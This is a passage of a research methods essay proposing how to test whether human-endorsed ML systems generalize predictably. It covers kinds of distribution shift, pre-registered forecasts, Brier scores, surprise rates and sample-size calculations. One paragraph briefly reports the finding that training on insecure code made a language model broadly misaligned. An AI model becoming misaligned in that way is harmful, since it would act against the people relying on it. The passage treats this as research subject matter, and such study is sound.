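The result could depend on the mix of shifts tested. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) restates a distinction between diversity shift, in which a system meets inputs it never saw in training, and correlation shift, in which a misleading association changes or reverses. The rule about the door might still work for an unfamiliar disease, but it would fail if nurses began to put the sickest patients at the back. An outside team that chose only correlation shifts would make this rule seem not to generalize at all. The team should record in advance how common each kind of shift will be, draw the shifts at random, and report the results for each kind separately.

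### Forecasts before results

In 2023, TurnTrout asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to forecast the behaviour of a maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. Readers had to say what the agent would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and give percentages for more detailed claims. One reader predicted that the agent would head for the corner but turn aside for cheese within about five squares.

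*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that the agent reached the cheese in 69.1% of the test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. A formula based on four distances predicted 83.3% of its choices, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would get the cheese. One distance seemed to have the opposite effect to what the team expected, but Peli, a team member, later found this was a statistical artefact. Forecast questions should therefore be about things anyone can count, such as whether the agent reaches the cheese.

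Readers posted their forecasts publicly, and one mentioned having talked to the team about its results. A stricter study would collect forecasts privately. It could use the form from *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023), on which researchers state the question, data, measures and baselines before training, then record the final method and any change of plan before testing. Six PhD students tried the form, and three of them described responses to a disappointing result that would have meant going back to the test data, so the outside team should hold that data.

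It should also hold the forecasts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 forecasts about unreleased models and, most usefully, the results that would prove each one wrong, but the registration was internal.

The order matters too. The developers first hand over their finished systems. The doctors then list the ways each system might fail, without knowing the shifts. Next, the outside team describes the shifts, and the doctors estimate the probability of failure under each. Testing starts only after they have given these estimates.

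The doctors' predictions should also be compared with baselines that use no information about a system's method. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better (average correlation 0.53) than an analyst's forecast did (0.30). One baseline should therefore predict each system's behaviour from that of the other systems in the study.

Another baseline could be a language model. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in results, but it underestimated large changes. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a model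 to forecast another model's behavior. On a type of question left out of its training, the trained model beat leading models that hadn't been trained to forecast.

Such baselines could be hard to beat. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from its past responses and uses them to predict its decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate in subjects and framings new to the predictor.

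### Loss, spread and forecast error

Average loss, spread and forecast error need separate measurements. Let L be the harm that training run r causes under shift s, beyond the lowest harm any known method achieves there. The researchers can split it into four parts:

L = μ + aᵣ + bₛ + cᵣₛ

μ is the group's average loss. aᵣ is how much worse than average run r is under every shift, bₛ is how much harder shift s is for every run, and cᵣₛ is what remains. The spread across runs comes from a, and the spread across shifts from b. If c is large, each run fails under different shifts. Each run needs many patients under each shift, or chance variation between patients will look like c.

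The Brier score, which Wessel and colleagues used for heat records, also works for forecasts of whether a system fails. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used it to compare language models with people, and found that the best models seemed to beat a crowd but did clearly worse than experts.

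Suppose a system faces five shifts and fails only under the fifth:

| Forecaster | Stated chance of failure under shifts 1 to 5 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen only successes | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.17 |
| Knows that one shift in five causes failure | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.16 |
| Understands the fault | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 70% | 0.02 |
| Trusts a wrong explanation | 60%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.25 |

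The last forecaster does about as badly as someone who says 50% every time.

Brier scores also fall when failures become rarer. If a system fails 5% of the time, a person who always predicts 5% scores about 0.05 without understanding the system. The researchers should therefore compare forecasters on the same systems, or measure how much each forecaster improves on always predicting the system's average failure rate.

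### Surprises

A surprise is a failure that no reviewer had listed. A case is one system tested under one shift, and the surprise rate is the share of cases with at least one surprise. Every system needs the same number of reviewers with the same amount of time, since more reviewers will list more failures. Lists need a maximum length, and entries as vague as "it may treat the wrong patient" shouldn't count. Judges who don't know which group a system belongs to would decide whether a failure matches an entry.

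A lower surprise rate doesn't always mean better foresight:

| For every 100 cases | Failures | Failures listed in advance | Surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other systems | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Endorsed systems | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The endorsed systems cause fewer surprises, but only because they fail less often. Reviewers foresaw a fifth of their failures, compared with a quarter of the other systems' failures.

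Almost any failure can look obvious afterwards. The team that found that training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned checked for this before publishing. They asked other researchers to rate how surprising each result on a long list would be, and hid the real results among plausible alternatives. The researchers rated the real ones highly surprising, according to the team's account quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The emergency study could do the same with its failures.

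### How many cases

Suppose 30% of cases in one group produce a surprise and 20% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

n = (1.96 · √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 · √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8))² / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 294

independent cases. The 0.25 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the bell curve for the 5% level and the 80% chance. Telling 30% from 25% would take 1,251 cases per group.

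Cases that share a system aren't independent, because a system that surprises people once is more likely to do so again. If each system faces m shifts and the correlation between its results is ρ, the required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten shifts and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs 824 cases, or 83 systems. Using that many systems is practical for networks like the 270 that judged brackets, but expensive for large language models.

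Testing every system on the same ten shifts would cause a similar problem, because training more systems can't show what would happen under an eleventh. The outside team needs many shifts, and the analysis must account for systems sharing them.

Testing whether approval helps more when reviewers have an explanation requires a still larger study, because detecting a ten-point difference between approval's effect with an explanation and its effect without one takes about four times as many cases in total as detecting a ten-point effect of approval.

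### What the results would mean

The researchers should name their main comparison before training, because a study with this many groups will produce some differences by chance.

| Result among equally successful systems | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Endorsed systems have lower forecast error and fewer surprises than others that are equally simple and rely equally on real causes | Supports the claim |
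| Endorsed systems have lower average loss, but people forecast them no better | Endorsement improves performance, not predictability |
| Explanations improve forecasts equally for approved and rejected systems | Understanding helps, and approval adds nothing |
| Simple systems do better whether or not doctors approve them | Simplicity does the work |
| Systems that rely on real causes do better whether or not doctors approve them | Causal knowledge does the work |
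| Approved systems do better only without training for approval | Approval works as a check but not as a reward |
| Endorsed systems do no better on any measure, and the study is large enough to rule out a useful benefit | Refutes the claim for this task |

The last result is hard to establish. With 294 independent cases per group, finding no difference in surprise rates would still be consistent with a true difference of up to about seven percentage points in either direction. With 1,251 per group, that range would narrow to about three and a half points in either direction.

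### Methods beyond the reviewers' understanding

The study works only if somebody can write a true explanation to give to one group and withhold from the other. Nobody can do that if no available expert understands the system's method. Researchers could imitate this situation with medical students as reviewers and specialists checking the explanations. But the students could learn what the specialists know, whereas an advanced system might use ideas that no person has. People might also fail to recognise such a system's failures, and then they couldn't count losses or surprises.

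Signs inside a network may help people predict its behavior even when they can't explain it. Li and colleagues examined attention, which controls how much each bracket influences the network's answer. If a network had certain attention patterns on familiar strings, it would probably follow the nesting rule on new ones. But when the researchers removed the patterns by making attention uniform, some of these networks followed the rule more closely. In those networks, the patterns predicted rule-following but also interfered with it, so it would have been a mistake to take them for the network's method.

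The researchers compared many similar networks, whose behaviour on new strings they could check, to learn what the patterns meant. They expect this to be harder with larger models and real tasks. If this method worked for a system nobody understood, people would be relying on the track record of similar systems, so its success would not be evidence that human-endorsed methods generalize more predictably.
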